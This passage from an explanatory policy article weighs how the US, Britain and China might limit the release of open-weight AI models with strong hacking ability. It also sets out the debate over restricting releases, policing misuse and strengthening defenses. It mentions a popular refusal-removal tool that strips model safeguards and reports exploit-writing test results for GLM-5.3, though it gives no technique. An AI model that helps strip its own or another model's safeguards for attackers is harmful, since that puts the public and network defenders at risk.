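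Congress had not settled the question by the end of the year. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026), Anthropic had circulated a bill that would let the government block a model only if it convinced a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates considered the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress. Such a power would be of little use against an open-weight model unless the government acted before the model's release.

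California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive models to take reasonable care against critical harms, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. De Gregorio argues that such duties favor closed models, because the developer of an open one can't control what people do with it.

Britain has no law that specifically governs the release of AI models. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British bill, as Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026). For now, the government can test models through AISI and prosecute people under the Computer Misuse Act.

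China's choices matter more because its companies make most of the leading open-weight models. In July, Uren suspected that Beijing would soon restrict them, since a government that values control was unlikely to accept powerful hacking models with removable safeguards. The draft export controls that followed on October 16 were milder. They cover 23 AI technologies but exempt technology already public through open-source releases or papers, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026). Other open-source exports would go through a simplified licensing process.

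Under the exemption, existing versions of GLM and Kimi can continue to circulate. Requiring a license for future releases, even a simplified one, could still let the government delay or refuse them. It is unclear how often it would do so, and the ministry says it aims to let most AI technology be exported freely.

### Why one country's limits bind weakly

If the United States banned its own companies from releasing strong open-weight models, attackers could still download Chinese ones. If it banned Chinese models, most criminals would ignore the ban, but American businesses would comply. Hugging Face, for example, would have lost the model it used to investigate the July break-in. Uren opposes a ban for this reason and notes that Chinese models are also cheaper.

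A country could have more effect by pressuring the large hosting sites and cloud companies within its borders. Hugging Face, GitHub and the largest Western cloud companies are all subject to American law. But Chinese developers could publish their models on Chinese sites, such as ModelScope, and attackers could rent servers elsewhere.

A strict Chinese limit on open model releases would have quite a strong effect today because the best open models come from a handful of Chinese companies, including Z.ai, Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and Alibaba. It would not affect weights that are already public, and developers elsewhere might eventually release comparable models. But attackers could have to wait months longer for better open models.

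### Restrict releases, police misuse or strengthen defenses?

People who want to restrict the release of models above some level of hacking ability argue that no measure taken after release reaches every copy. Fasano and colleagues conclude that GLM-5.3's weak safeguards "significantly increase the cyber capabilities available to malicious actors", although they accept that defenders can benefit too. In their tests, the model wrote working exploits for known browser flaws in 50 of 410 attempts (about 12%), compared with 56 successes for the restricted Claude Mythos Preview (Blanco, *GLM-5.3*, 2026).

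Blanco also reports a reply from the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who thinks the case for banning open models is weaker because nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 by October 6, more than a month after its release. The next day, CrowdStrike reported that the attacker of the South Korean banks had used GLM-5.3 for some sessions. This somewhat weakens Lambert's argument, though the model may have made little difference in that attack. Investigators also often can't identify the model behind an attack, so a month without a known case is weak evidence of safety.

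Others would punish misuse rather than restrict releases. They point out that restrictions also affect the many people who want an uncensored model for lawful purposes. Philipp Weidmann, who developed the popular refusal-removal tool, told Stokel-Walker that it merely "turns a model into an answering machine". *When Guardrails Go Wrong* argues that openness makes technology safer by exposing it to scrutiny, and accuses closed-model companies of lobbying against their competitors. Both sides have commercial motives, since Nvidia and Hugging Face benefit when more people run open models, but those motives don't show whether either side is right about the danger.

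Policing can also work when the attacker's tools are free, because police need to find the attacker rather than the model. In July, a British court sentenced two members of the hacking group Scattered Spider to five and a half years in prison each for breaking into Transport for London's network. Uren writes that a series of arrests suggests the police are finally bringing the group under control. But police act after the harm is done, and they can do little about a state-backed group or a criminal whose government won't cooperate.

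In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Uren and Saxe argue for putting less effort into denying attackers access to strong models. Uren calls that "an unwinnable battle" and wants governments to prepare for a world in which everyone can run a model as capable as Mythos 5. The cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand similarly urged organizations in June to prepare. This is good advice because better security helps no matter which company or country releases the next model.

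Supporters of restrictions can reply that government urging won't make slow defenders faster, and that holding back a model would give them more time. Supporters of policing can add that with stronger defenses alone, attackers can keep trying until they find a weaker target.

Investing in defense and prosecuting clear criminals are worthwhile even if every open model remains available. The case for a release threshold, however, depends on testing models before their weights are public, on defenders using the extra months, and on Chinese developers accepting the same limit. Z.ai's delay of GLM-5.3 is a small sign that at least one of them will hold back a model for safety reasons, but the delay was only two weeks, which is much easier for a company to accept than the months that slow defenders would need.
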